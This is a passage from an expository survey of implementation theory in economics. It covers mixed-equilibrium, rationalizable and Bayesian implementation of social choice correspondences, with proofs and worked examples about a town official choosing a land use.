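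Xiong proves that A is equivalent to B, C to D, and E to F when there are at least three agents, they maximize expected utility, and the mechanism can use lotteries. Requiring pure equilibria therefore never reduces the set of implementable rules. A and B are also equivalent to ignoring mixed equilibria altogether, provided that the outcome of a pure equilibrium may be a lottery. The planner can randomize herself, as she does in Mezzetti and Renou's mechanism when all announcements agree.

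The three pairs differ. The four-outcome rule satisfies A but not C, because no equilibrium can lead to b for certain. An official who accepts every use at every state can satisfy C, but she cannot satisfy E if there is a state in which nobody cares which use she picks. In that state, every message profile is an equilibrium, and so is any random choice among messages, so some equilibrium has a random outcome.

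Each pair has its own exact condition. For A and B, the rule must accept all of F(θ) at θ′ if no lottery overtakes the even lottery over F(θ) for any agent between θ and θ′. The planner doesn't need to check uneven lotteries, because if any of them is overtaken, so is the even one. Suppose a lottery y overtakes another lottery p over F(θ). The even lottery gives every member of F(θ) positive probability, so it is equivalent to drawing from p with some probability and from another lottery r otherwise. Replacing p with y in this mixture gives a lottery that overtakes the even one.

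For C, D, E and F, the planner applies Maskin's test to each accepted outcome separately, but lets agents object by asking for lotteries. For E and F, she must also rule out states in which every agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

All three conditions include a correction that serves the same purpose as Sjöström's procedure for removing harmful options. The correction is much simpler than that procedure because, if a dissenter likes some outcome less than the one they would replace, the planner can add a small chance of every outcome to the dissenter's options. The other agents then accept the result only if they like all outcomes equally. For E and F, the planner therefore needs to correct only the options of an agent who already has their worst outcome.

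If every agent always has a single favourite, definition A needs no correction. With at least three agents, set-monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for implementation under all utilities that fit the rankings, and no-veto power is not required.

The even lottery over F(θ) is also easier to use under the weaker reading than as a way of breaking ties. If the planner accepts only the lottery, she must be able to eliminate it as an equilibrium whenever the set changes. If she wants to implement the set, she has to eliminate it only when some member of F(θ) becomes unacceptable. If the set only grows, the lottery can remain an equilibrium because all its outcomes are still acceptable.

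In return, she may give up some of what full implementation was meant to provide. An official who wants the neighbours to choose between the orchard and the playground needs C or D, because under A she might offer them only a draw. The draw may also be inefficient, like the even lottery used to break ties, because everyone may prefer a guaranteed compromise.

### Objections to relying on mixed equilibria

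People rarely toss coins to decide what to report, which is one objection to counting mixed equilibria. Mezzetti and Renou reply that a mixed strategy can describe the other agents' uncertainty about what someone will do, even if that person makes a definite choice. They also cite Harsanyi's 1973 result that almost every mixed equilibrium is close to a pure equilibrium of a game in which agents are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. In the four-outcome game at θ′, for example, agent 1 may have a slight private reason to favour Top or Bottom, and so make a definite choice that looks random to agent 2. Assuming that agents know one another's preferences exactly is at best a simplification. Xiong's equivalence gives a further reply to the objection, since the planner can do the randomizing.

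A second difficulty is that the mixed equilibrium may not last. If agent 1 thinks Left is even slightly more likely than Right, Top becomes strictly better, and agent 2 then does better with Left. Agents who adjust to each other's behaviour would therefore drift towards a or c, and b would rarely occur. Mezzetti and Renou point to experiments in which mixed equilibria predict behaviour well in some coordination games and games of chicken. This evidence is relevant to the two-by-two game, which is a coordination game at θ′, but less relevant to a mechanism in which agents announce states, replacements and integers.

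*Compellingness in Nash Implementation* suggests a way to decide which mixed equilibria matter. One version of the paper calls a mixed equilibrium compelling if its outcome is better for the agents than that of any pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium in the four-outcome game is not compelling, because it gives each agent an expected utility of 1.5, while agent 1 gets 3 from a and agent 2 gets 3 from c. A planner who ignores mixed equilibria that are not compelling would expect only a and c at θ′, and would not regard the rule as fully implemented.

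Maskin's definition D is the cautious choice because it counts mixed equilibria when they produce bad outcomes but does not rely on them to produce good ones. This asymmetry makes sense for a planner who doubts that people play mixed equilibria but cannot rule it out, though Mezzetti and Renou see no good reason for it.

The general mechanisms also use integer games, which have the problems described earlier. Mezzetti and Renou avoid integer games in environments where the planner can always give one agent something as good as any outcome while leaving everyone else with the worst one. The standard example is dividing goods, where the planner can give Ana her bundle and leave the others with nothing. When Ana alone dissents, the others then have a reason to object, and their objections start a finite game.

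With at least three agents, the draft's stronger version of set-monotonicity suffices for a finite mechanism if there is at least one agent whose favourites, among the outcomes the rule ever accepts, are always acceptable. The weak Pareto correspondence satisfies this second requirement. More recently, *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (Xiong, 2025) gives a positive result for finite mechanisms with lotteries that requires neither this kind of environment nor payments.

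Mixed implementation can also depend on outcomes that the planner would never want to carry out. Chopra and colleagues suppose that some outcomes are off limits at some states, even when an agent departs from equilibrium by mistake. They find that one such restriction at one state makes the strong Pareto correspondence impossible to implement if all preferences with single favourites are possible, and the top cycle impossible to implement if all strict rankings are possible.

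Suppose the official must never build the car park at θ, even after a mistake, and the car park is not the only Pareto optimal use at θ. Now let all the neighbours move the car park to the top of their rankings and change nothing else, so that it becomes the only Pareto optimal use. The neighbours can still reach only the orchard and the playground by deviating from an equilibrium for θ, and they rank these two as before. The old equilibrium is therefore still an equilibrium, and the official builds an orchard or a playground even though everybody ranks the car park first.

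## Replacing equilibrium with rationalizable play

At state 3 of the energy example, if Alice and Bob each aim for their own favourite, the authority's two-by-two table gives coal, which is not acceptable. Nash equilibrium excludes this case by assuming that each consumer correctly predicts the other's message.

*Rationalizability*, which Bernheim and Pearce proposed independently in 1984, drops the assumption that agents' beliefs are correct. Agents still choose best replies to their beliefs, and this is common knowledge. Another reason to study it, which Xiong (2023) gives in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, is that a planner usually needs rationalizable implementation if she wants her mechanism to keep working when agents know slightly less about one another than the model assumes.

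### Deleting messages that are never best replies

Fix a mechanism and a state θ. An agent's belief is a probability distribution over the other agents' messages.

1. Delete every message that is not a best reply to any belief.
2. Delete every remaining message that is not a best reply to any belief about the messages that the others have left.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to delete.

The surviving messages are *rationalizable* at θ, and S(θ) denotes the collection of all agents' surviving messages. In an infinite game, the deletion may have to continue even after infinitely many rounds.

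An equivalent description of S(θ) is easier to use in proofs. A collection of messages is *self-supporting* if each message in it is a best reply to some belief that the others also send messages from the collection. S(θ) is the largest self-supporting collection.

At state 1 of the energy example, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so the first round deletes Right. Alice would play Bottom only if she believed Bob might play Right, so the second round deletes Bottom. Top and Left survive and lead to oil. At state 3, each of the four messages is a best reply to some belief, so nothing is deleted and all four energy sources can occur.

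A mechanism fully implements F in rationalizable strategies if, at every state θ, the outcomes of the rationalizable message profiles are exactly the members of F(θ). The authority's table does not meet this condition at state 3. A mechanism that meets it has no coordination problem, because every combination of rationalizable messages leads to an accepted outcome.

### Why functions made the two theories look alike

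Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011), in *Rationalizable implementation*, studied social choice functions and found that a strict form of Maskin monotonicity is necessary. Whenever f(θ) ≠ f(θ′), there must be an agent i and an outcome y, possibly a lottery, with

u_i(f(θ), θ) > u_i(y, θ) and u_i(y, θ′) > u_i(f(θ), θ′).

Maskin's condition allows a tie in the first comparison. With lotteries, this difference matters only if f(θ) is agent i's worst outcome at θ. Otherwise the planner can break the tie by mixing a small chance of something worse into y.

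For a finite mechanism, the proof is short. Suppose the mechanism implements f, and take any rationalizable profile at θ.

1. The best reply to the others' messages is itself rationalizable, so it leads to f(θ). No deviation can therefore be better than f(θ), and the profile is a Nash equilibrium.
2. A deviation that is exactly as good as f(θ) is also a best reply, so it is rationalizable and leads to f(θ) itself. All other deviations are strictly worse.
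3. If f(θ′) differs from f(θ), the profile cannot be an equilibrium at θ′. Some agent must then prefer one of the strictly worse outcomes.

Step 1 explains the resemblance to Nash implementation. If only one outcome is acceptable, agents with different beliefs still expect the same outcome, so it does not matter whether their beliefs are correct. This no longer holds when F(θ) has several members, because each agent may expect a different one.

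Bergemann and colleagues also show that the strict condition is sufficient if the function is *responsive*, meaning that it selects different outcomes at different states, and if f(θ) is never any agent's worst outcome. Both requirements are restrictive. For example, no function is responsive if there are more states than outcomes.

Xiong removes both conditions for three or more agents. An agent is *inactive* at θ if f(θ) is their worst outcome at θ. Every message of an inactive agent is rationalizable, because the agent's best replies already lead to the worst outcome and no other message can do worse. The planner therefore learns nothing from inactive agents and has to ignore them without knowing who they are. In one of Xiong's examples, a different agent is inactive at each state.

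| State | Planner wants | Agents who rank it first | Inactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 2 | b | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | c | 1, 3, 4 | 2 |

The planner implements outcome a if agents 1, 2 and 3 all report state 1, whatever agent 4 reports, and treats the other two states in the same way.

Xiong's test for responsive functions follows the rounds of deletion. For each true state, the agents must be able to eliminate the false states one by one in some order. Each elimination requires an agent who has a strict objection to the false state's outcome and is active at every state not yet eliminated, including the true one. A separate condition covers states with only one active agent. If every agent is always active, the order does not matter and the test reduces to strict Maskin monotonicity. Xiong therefore attributes the resemblance between the two theories, for functions,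 to the assumption that f(θ) is never anyone's worst outcome.

Without responsiveness, the planner may also have to treat several states as one. Suppose f selects the same outcome at states 2 and 3, and at state 2 nobody has a reason to object when everyone reports state 3. This is harmless in Nash implementation. But if both reports are rationalizable, some agents may report state 2 and others state 3, and a mechanism that punishes disagreement would then produce the wrong outcome. Xiong's complete characterization groups such states together and compares the groups.

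Jain, Korpela and Lombardi extend these results in two 2022 working papers. *Two-Player Rationalizable Implementation* characterizes the implementable functions for two agents, and *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation* gives another necessary and sufficient condition for a function to be implementable.

### Uniform monotonicity

Kunimoto and Serrano showed in 2019 that the resemblance disappears for correspondences. Their condition is *uniform monotonicity*. For all states θ and θ′,

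L_i(x, θ) ⊆ L_i(x, θ′) for every agent i and every x ∈ F(θ) implies F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′),

where the lower contour sets include lotteries. If the planner drops a member of F(θ) at θ′, some lottery or outcome must have overtaken some member of F(θ) in an agent's ranking, but it need not be the dropped member. Set-monotonicity, the condition for mixed equilibrium, is similar, except that it also counts outcomes that only draw level.

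Every Maskin monotonic rule is uniformly monotonic, and the two conditions are equivalent for functions. The plurality rule still fails uniform monotonicity, for the same reason it fails set-monotonicity.

For larger sets of accepted outcomes, the condition can be very weak. Kunimoto and Serrano point to an exchange economy in which the accepted allocations give a consumer bundles on different indifference curves. Uniform monotonicity restricts the rule only if, for every one of these bundles, whatever the consumer considered no better than that bundle remains no better under the new preferences. A change in tastes that meets this requirement for one bundle will usually fail it for another.

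### A rule that depends on wrong beliefs

Kunimoto and Serrano give an example with two agents, two states and four or more outcomes. With four outcomes, the rankings are as follows.

| | At α | At β |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's ranking | a4, a1, a2, a3 | a4, a1, a2, a3 |
| Agent 2's ranking | a4, a2, a3, a1 | a4, a3, a1, a2 |
| Accepted | a1, a2, a3, a4 | a4 |

From α to β, the only change in preferences is that a2 falls from second best to worst for agent 2. Neither a1 nor a3 falls in anyone's ranking, even when we include lotteries, because only a2's utility changes and it decreases. The planner nevertheless drops both at β, so Maskin monotonicity fails at a1 and a3. Uniform monotonicity holds because a2, which is also in F(α), falls below a1 and a3. It also holds from β to α because the planner accepts only a4 at β and accepts it at α too.

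This game implements the rule in rationalizable strategies.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| **Row 2** | a2 | a1 | a1 | a3 |
| **Row 3** | a1 | a2 | a1 | a3 |
| **Row 4** | a3 | a3 | a3 | a4 |

At α, every message is a best reply to some message of the other agent.

- Agent 1, who chooses the row, wants a1 if agent 2 chooses one of the first three columns. Rows 1 and 3 give it against column 1, rows 1 and 2 against column 2, and rows 2 and 3 against column 3. Against column 4, row 4 is best.
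- Agent 2 wants a2 if agent 1 chooses one of the first three rows. Column 3 gives it against row 1, column 1 against row 2, and column 2 against row 3. Against row 4, column 4 is best.

Nothing is deleted, so all four outcomes can occur. At β, agent 2 no longer wants a2. Column 4 gives a3 against the first three rows and a4 against the last, and agent 2 prefers it to every other column whichever row agent 1 plays. The first round therefore deletes columns 1 to 3. Agent 1 then prefers row 4, which gives a4, to the other rows, which give a3, so only row 4 and column 4 survive.

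The game relies on agents being able to mispredict each other. Suppose agent 1 plays row 1, expecting column 1 and outcome a1, while agent 2 plays column 3, expecting row 1 and outcome a2. Agent 2 is right and agent 1 is wrong, so the outcome is a2. If their beliefs have to be correct, a1, a2 and a3 never occur. Up to a change of unit and zero point, agent 2's utilities at α are 5 for a4, 4 for a2, 3 for a3 and 1 for a1. Agent 2 therefore plays one of the first three columns only if the row that gives a2 there has a probability of at least two thirds, so agent 2 can use at most one of these columns in equilibrium. But if agent 2 uses one, agent 1 never plays that row, because another row gives a1 against the same column and does equally well against column 4. The only equilibrium at α, pure or mixed, therefore leads to a4.

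The example is artificial because both agents like a4 best at both states, so a planner who needs only weak implementation can choose a4 without asking anyone. The example shows how much the two kinds of full implementation can differ, but it gives little reason to want this particular rule.

### Why uniform monotonicity is necessary

Suppose a mechanism fully implements F in rationalizable strategies, there are finitely many outcomes, and nothing overtakes any member of F(θ) for any agent between θ and θ′. The proof shows that every message rationalizable at θ is also rationalizable at θ′.

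1. Take a message in S(θ) for agent i. It is a best reply at θ to some belief about the others' messages in S(θ). Against every profile that the belief allows, it leads to a member of F(θ).
2. For each x in F(θ), there is a number k ≥ 0 such that, for every outcome z, u_i(z, θ′) − u_i(x, θ′) ≤ k[u_i(z, θ) − u_i(x, θ)]. In words, replacing x with z gains at most k times as much at θ′ as it did at θ. Such a number exists because expected utility is linear in probabilities and nothing has overtaken x.
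3. If k = 0 for some x that the agent considers possible, x is one of agent i's favourites at θ′. The message is then a best reply at θ′ to the belief that the others will certainly play a profile that leads to x.
4. Otherwise, divide the probability of each profile by its k and rescale the results to add up to 1. Under this new belief, the expected gain from any deviation at θ′ is at most a positive multiple of the expected gain at θ under the old belief, which was not positive. The message is therefore a best reply at θ′.
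5. S(θ) is thus self-supporting at θ′, so it lies inside S(θ′). Since the mechanism implements F, it follows that F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′).

Kunimoto and Serrano's published proof keeps the old belief, relying on the claim that the message is a best reply to each profile the belief allows. But a message can be a best reply to a belief without being a best reply to each of those profiles, so the old belief may no longer work. Suppose F(θ) contains an agent's best and worst outcomes, with utilities 2 and 0. One message leads to either of them, depending on the other agents' messages, and another guarantees a middle outcome with utility 1. At θ the agent can justify the first message by believing that the best and worst outcomes are equally likely. At θ′ the middle outcome's utility rises to 1.2. No outcome has overtaken the best or the worst, but the second message is now better under the old belief. The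 agent can still justify the first message by giving the best outcome a probability of 0.6.

The proof in Kunimoto and Serrano's 2016 draft averages over the belief instead, which establishes only a weaker condition that also compares the lower contour sets of lotteries over F(θ). In the example just given, the middle outcome is now preferred to the even lottery between the other two, so the weaker condition would let the planner drop them, which the proof with adjusted beliefs rules out.

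### When it is sufficient

With three or more agents, Kunimoto and Serrano state that uniform monotonicity is sufficient under three further conditions.

- At each state, every agent likes some lottery less than all the accepted outcomes.
- The set accepted at one state never lies inside the set accepted at another. This extends responsiveness to correspondences.
- If the planner accepts several outcomes at one state, the agents do not all share a favourite among them at any other state.

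The four-outcome example violates all three conditions, so none of them is necessary. The conditions also exclude common rules. The town official accepts the car park at θ′ although Ana and Carla rank it last, which violates the first condition unless the official can threaten to fine them. If all strict rankings are possible, the weak Pareto correspondence accepts every outcome at some states, which violates the second condition.

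In their mechanism, each agent reports a state, names an accepted outcome for every state, and votes in the election of a "king". If everyone reports the same state and nobody objects, the planner carries out the outcome that the king named for that state. Agent 1 may believe that agent 2 will be king and has named agent 1's favourite accepted outcome. Agent 2 may believe the same of agent 3, and so on in a circle. Since agent 1 does not expect to be king, agent 1 is indifferent about which accepted outcome to name. If agent 1 becomes king after all, the planner carries out the outcome agent 1 named, so every accepted outcome can occur.

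The mechanism must also exclude false reports, and the argument that it does so has a gap. Suppose there are three agents and five outcomes, and the planner accepts a, b and c at state 1 but a, b and d at state 2. In both states, agent 1 ranks a first, agent 2 ranks b first, agent 3 ranks c first, and everyone ranks the fifth outcome last. The only difference in preferences is that d moves above b in agent 1's ranking at state 2. This rule satisfies uniform monotonicity and all three further conditions. But if the true state is 2, all three agents can report state 1, each expecting a king who has named their favourite. No objection could bring any of them something better, so these reports are rationalizable and can lead to c, which the planner rejects. The preference reversal that uniform monotonicity guarantees gives agent 1 no reason to object, because it involves b and agent 1 expects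 a.

The theorem may still be true, since another mechanism could work, but this one does not prove it. Kunimoto and Serrano had already corrected the sufficiency result once, after Ritesh Jain found an error in their first draft and suggested adding responsiveness.

### Accepted outcomes that come from a lottery

In that example, the false reports survive because each agent can hope for a different member of the set. This could not happen if the planner drew the outcome from the set herself. Whether she may do so depends on what it means to implement a set. Kunimoto and Serrano require every rationalizable profile to lead to a member of F(θ), which rules out lotteries when the members are sure outcomes. Jain (2021), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice correspondences*, lets a profile lead to a lottery and requires that the outcomes with positive probability in these lotteries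 be exactly the members of F(θ). Mezzetti and Renou interpret the set in the same way for mixed equilibria.

Jain finds that a condition called *r-monotonicity* is necessary under this reading. According to the abstract of Jain's 2018 seminar, it is strictly weaker than Maskin monotonicity. With at least three agents and some additional conditions, it is also sufficient. Jain's 2019 working paper of the same title shows that the additional conditions are unnecessary for a correspondence that never accepts just one outcome, which is implementable exactly when it is r-monotonic. A likely reason is that the planner can then reward and punish agents by changing only the odds among accepted outcomes.

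A two-by-two game is enough to implement the four-outcome rule under Jain's reading.

| | Agent 2: Draw | Agent 2: Fourth |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Draw** | equal chance of a1, a2, a3 or a4 | a3 |
| **Agent 1: Fourth** | a3 | a4 |

At α, agent 2 prefers the draw, worth 3.25, to a3, worth 3. Agent 1's utilities are 4 for a4, 3 for a1, 2 for a2 and 1 for a3, so agent 1 also prefers the draw, worth 2.5, to a3. Both agents may therefore choose Draw, and all four messages are rationalizable. At β, agent 2's utility for a2 falls to 0, which lowers the value of the draw to 2.25. Agent 2 then prefers Fourth whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 also chooses Fourth and the result is a4.

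The same game also implements the rule in mixed Nash equilibrium as Mezzetti and Renou define it, since both agents choosing Draw is an equilibrium at α. This agrees with a general result that Xiong proves in the work comparing six definitions of mixed implementation. With at least three agents, every rationalizably implementable correspondence is also implementable in mixed Nash equilibrium, even if it violates no-veto power.

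The test for definition A is much of the reason. If F is rationalizably implementable and some member of F(θ) is not in F(θ′), uniform monotonicity guarantees that some y has overtaken some x in F(θ). As explained earlier, some lottery has then also overtaken the even lottery over F(θ), as the test requires. Xiong shows that the corrections to the test also carry over.

The theorem applies to definition A but not to Maskin's definition D, under which every accepted outcome must be the certain outcome of a pure equilibrium. The four-outcome rule fails definition D because it is not Maskin monotonic, and adding a third agent whose preferences never change would not help. The theorem also does not imply that the same mechanism works for both solution concepts. Kunimoto and Serrano's four-by-four game implements the rule in rationalizable strategies, but its only Nash equilibrium at α leads to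 a4. A planner who expects equilibrium play would need a game like the two-by-two one, which gives the agents a random draw.

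## When agents have private information

So far, the agents have been assumed to know the state, whether they play an equilibrium or any rationalizable messages. Suppose instead that only Ben knows whether the ground of the empty plot is wet or dry. The official accepts an orchard (a) or a playground (b) on either kind of ground, and Ben always prefers the orchard. Her correspondence therefore has four selections, each a function that assigns one acceptable outcome to each kind of ground.

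| Function | If wet | If dry |
|---|---|---|
| aa | orchard | orchard |
| ab | orchard | playground |
| ba | playground | orchard |
| bb | playground | playground |

No mechanism has an equilibrium that produces ab, because Ana and Carla cannot tell dry ground from wet, and Ben could get the orchard on dry ground by sending the message he sends on wet ground. The same argument rules out ba. What Ben tells the official on dry ground therefore depends on what she does on wet ground.

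The official might accept this and ask only for the same use in both states. A correspondence can't express that goal because it lists the acceptable outcomes for each state separately. She needs a *social choice set*, a set H of functions that each assign an outcome to every state. Her goal is now H = {aa, bb}. A correspondence is the special case in which H contains all the selections, a property Kunimoto and colleagues call a Cartesian product structure.

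### Types and Bayesian equilibrium

An agent's private information is their *type*, written t_i, and a state is now a list of all agents' types. Each agent has beliefs about the others' types. U_i(f | t_i) is the utility that type t_i of agent i expects from the function f, given those beliefs.

A strategy assigns a message to each of an agent's types. The strategies form a *Bayesian equilibrium* if no type of any agent expects to gain by sending a different message. A mechanism fully implements H if every function in H results from some equilibrium and every equilibrium results in a function in H.

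The official can fully implement {aa, bb} in pure strategies by letting the three neighbours vote between the two uses. Ana and Carla know nothing about the ground, so each votes the same way in both states. If they agree, their choice wins in both states. If they disagree, Ben's vote decides, and he votes for the orchard in both states. A unanimous vote for either use is an equilibrium, so both aa and bb occur.

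### Closure

The vote fails if all three neighbours know whether the ground is wet, because they can then all vote for the orchard on wet ground and for the playground on dry ground. Nobody can change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium, with outcome function ab.

No other mechanism would do better. Any mechanism that implements {aa, bb} has one equilibrium that always gives the orchard and another that always gives the playground. If the neighbours know the state, they can play the first equilibrium when the ground is wet and the second when it is dry.

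The general condition concerns events that are common knowledge. A set of states E is such an event if, whichever state occurs, every agent knows whether it lies in E. H satisfies *closure* if, for any two functions f and g in H and any such E, H also contains the function that equals f on E and g everywhere else. Every implementable set satisfies closure, because the agents can play the equilibrium for f on E and the one for g elsewhere. (All conditions on H ignore states that the agents know to be impossible.)

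When everyone knows the state, every set of states is a common knowledge event. Closure then requires H to contain every function formed by recombining its members across states, so H consists of all the selections from some correspondence. This is why Palfrey can use correspondences without loss of generality under complete information.

At the other extreme, closure requires nothing if the only event that can be common knowledge is the whole set of states. This happens when there are at least two agents and every combination of their types is possible. Ana can't rule out any of Ben's types, and Ben can't rule out any of hers, so any two states are linked by a chain in which Ana or Ben can't tell each state from the next. Saglam (2008), in *A Note on Jackson's Theorems in Bayesian Implementation*, shows that every social choice set satisfies closure exactly when the possible states meet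 a condition called "connection".

### Incentive compatibility

A function f is *incentive compatible* if, for every agent i and all types t_i and t_i′,

U_i(f | t_i) ≥ U_i(f with i reporting t_i′ | t_i),

where the other agents report truthfully. If H is implementable, every function in it must satisfy this condition, since any type can imitate the equilibrium messages of another. The functions ab and ba fail it.

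With three or more agents who all know the state, the corresponding requirement imposed no restriction, because the planner could overrule a lone dissenter. Here nobody can contradict Ben about the ground. Palfrey notes an exception when information is non-exclusive, meaning that the other agents' reports together reveal what any single agent knows. The planner can then check each report against the rest.

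### Bayesian monotonicity

If f is incentive compatible, honest reporting is an equilibrium of the mechanism that applies f to the agents' reported types, but the mechanism may have other equilibria. Palfrey illustrates this with an example from Holmström and Myerson. It has three outcomes, p, q and r, and two agents, each with two equally likely types that are independent of the other agent's type.

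| Utility | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1, type 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Agent 2, type 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2, type 2 | 2 | 1 | −8 |

The function f selects q whenever agent 2 has type 2. If agent 2 has type 1, f selects p when agent 1 has type 1 and r when agent 1 has type 2. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is both agents always reporting type 2, which gives q in every state. Agent 1 cannot change this outcome by reporting differently, and agent 2 could only change it to r.

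A *deception* α is a rule that tells each type which type to report. If agents follow it, the planner who applies f gets f∘α, the function that f assigns to the false reports. H is *Bayesian monotonic* if, whenever f is in H but f∘α is not, there are an agent i, a type t_i and a function y with

U_i(y∘α | t_i) > U_i(f∘α | t_i), and

U_i(f | t_i′) ≥ U_i(y with i reporting α_i(t_i) | t_i′) for every type t_i′ of agent i.

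The first line gives some agent a reason to object when everyone follows the deception. The second line ensures that no type of that agent would raise the same objection if everyone were honest. It covers all types because the planner cannot tell which type is objecting.

In the example, agent 1 can object by asking for a function y that gives q if agent 2 reports type 1 and r if agent 2 reports type 2. Under the deception, agent 2 always reports type 2, so type 2 of agent 1 would get r, worth 9, instead of q, worth 4. Under honest reporting, type 2 of agent 1 gets 6.5 from either y or f, while type 1 of agent 1 gets only 0.5 from y and 1.5 from f. Palfrey builds this objection into the mechanism by letting agent 1 add the word "lie", which reverses agent 2's report.

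A planner might not need the extra message if she accepts more than one social choice function. Suppose she also accepts the function that always selects q, so that H has two members. The simple mechanism has no pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes other than these two functions. If agent 2 ever reports type 1, agent 1's best response is to report honestly, and agent 2 must then report honestly too. If agent 2 always reports type 2, the outcome is always q. Asking agents for their types is therefore enough to implement H fully.

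We can see why Bayesian monotonicity is necessary by taking an equilibrium that leads to f and supposing that everyone plays as if their false types were real.

1. The result is f∘α. If H does not contain it, this can't be an equilibrium, so some type t_i has a better message m.
2. Let y be the function that results when agent i always sends m and the others play the original equilibrium. Then t_i prefers y∘α to f∘α.
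3. In the original equilibrium no type of agent i gains by sending m, so every type finds f at least as good as y.

The argument has the same form as the proof for Maskin monotonicity, but it uses a whole function instead of a single outcome and a deception instead of a change of state.

### When the three conditions suffice

According to Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, Postlewaite and Schmeidler showed in 1986 that Bayesian monotonicity is necessary for implementation, and Palfrey and Srivastava found sufficient conditions for exchange economies in 1989. Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, then showed that with at least three agents in an *economic* environment, a social choice set is implementable exactly when it satisfies closure, incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity. An environment is economic if, whatever the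 planner chooses, at least two agents would always prefer something else. The standard case is dividing goods among people who always want more.

Serrano and Vohra point out that many well-known functions for exchange economies violate Bayesian monotonicity, so they cannot be implemented. Like most results on Bayesian implementation, the theorem does not cover the case of two agents. For that case, Korpela and Lombardi (2020), in *Closure under interim utility equivalence implies two-agent Bayesian implementation*, give a sufficient condition for functions when types are independent and each agent's preferences depend only on their own information.

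Outside economic environments, the three conditions are not enough for implementation. Saglam's *A Unified Implementation Theory* (2001) extends an example of Jackson's with four agents, two outcomes (a and b) and three states. Agents 1 and 2 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and agents 3 and 4 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. In states 1 and 3, agents 1 and 2 prefer a, while agents 3 and 4 prefer b. In state 2, all four agents are indifferent.

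The planner wants the same outcome in every state, so H = {always a, always b}. Closure holds because the only event that is common knowledge is the full set of three states. The other two conditions hold because lies cannot change a constant function. But any mechanism that implemented H would have one equilibrium for a and another for b, and the agents could combine them.

| State | Agents 1 and 2 play | Agents 3 and 4 play | Outcome |
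|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the equilibrium for a | the equilibrium for a | a |
| 2 | the equilibrium for a | the equilibrium for b | either |
| 3 | the equilibrium for b | the equilibrium for b | b |

Agents care about the effects of their messages only in states 1 and 3, and in each of those states everyone plays the same equilibrium. The combination is therefore also an equilibrium, although its result is not in H. Only the possibility of state 2 keeps states 1 and 3 from being common knowledge when they occur, and it gives no one a reason to deviate, because everyone is indifferent to what happens there. For such environments, Jackson gives a stronger condition, combining Bayesian monotonicity with a version of no-veto power, that is sufficient but not necessary.

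### Borrowing incentives from another member of the set

Incentive compatibility applies to each function in H separately because in equilibrium everyone correctly predicts which function they are heading for. Rationalizable play drops this assumption, and Kunimoto and colleagues show that a weaker condition, *setwise incentive compatibility*, then becomes necessary. For every agent i and every f′ in H there must be some f in H such that

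U_i(f | t_i) ≥ U_i(f′ with i reporting t_i′ | t_i) for all types t_i and t_i′.

An agent may gain by lying under f′, provided that honesty under some other acceptable function is at least as good for the agent as that lie. Suppose agent i expects the others to play the strategies that lead to f′. A best reply to this belief is rationalizable, so combining it with those strategies must lead to some function f in H. Since it is a best reply, agent i cannot do better by imitating another type. The proof requires best replies to exist, which finite mechanisms guarantee.

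In Ben's case, two of the official's four selections, ab and ba, are not incentive compatible. The correspondence as a whole is still setwise incentive compatible, because Ben likes aa at least as much as anything he could get by lying under the others. The vote among the three neighbours implements the whole correspondence in rationalizable strategies. If Ben expects Ana and Carla to agree, his vote does not matter to him, so he may vote for the orchard on wet ground and the playground on dry ground. If they then disagree, his vote decides and the result is ab. The vote therefore implements {aa, bb} if the neighbours play a pure equilibrium, and all four selections if their beliefs may be wrong.

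The gain comes from using social choice sets instead of functions. According to *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023), incentive compatibility remains necessary for functions under rationalizability and level-k reasoning, where agents think only a limited number of steps ahead. De Clippel and colleagues showed in 2019 that it is not necessary for social choice sets under level-k reasoning. Kunimoto and colleagues use the weaker condition to implement efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, at least approximately, in settings where Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no equilibrium can achieve it.

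### When the planner does not know the agents' beliefs

To check incentive compatibility, the official has to know how likely Ana thinks each of Ben's types is. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, ask when the official doesn't need to know this. A function is *ex post incentive compatible* if, at every state, no agent who knew the others' types would gain by lying when the others are honest. Such a function is incentive compatible whatever the agents believe about each other's types, because a lie that doesn't help in any state can't help on average.

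The converse is less obvious. Suppose that, for every specification of the agents' beliefs, the planner can find a mechanism with an equilibrium whose outcomes are always acceptable (partial implementation). Must some acceptable function then be ex post incentive compatible?

If a social choice function can be implemented whatever agents believe about each other's types, it must satisfy the ex post incentive constraints. When Ana is certain of Ben's type, her incentive constraint depends only on the outcomes for that type of Ben. Repeating this for each of his types, and then for the other agents, gives exactly the ex post constraints. They all apply to the same function because the planner accepts only one.

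With a correspondence, the planner may use different selections for different beliefs, and there may be no single selection that satisfies all the constraints. Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence can fail. The following example illustrates the failure with different numbers from theirs. Ben still knows whether the ground is wet and prefers the orchard to the playground. Ana knows whether she needs a parking space. If she does, the official accepts only the car park, which is worth 1 to Ana, and the other uses are worth 0 to her. If she doesn't, the official accepts either the orchard or the playground, and Ana's utilities depend on the ground.

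| Ana needs no parking | Orchard | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dry ground | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

No selection is ex post incentive compatible:

- If the official lets the choice between orchard and playground depend on the ground, Ben lies whenever the truth would bring the playground.
- If she always builds the orchard when Ana needs no parking, then on dry ground Ana gets 0 and would gain 0.4 by claiming that she needs a space.
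- If she always builds the playground in that case, Ana has the same reason to lie on wet ground.

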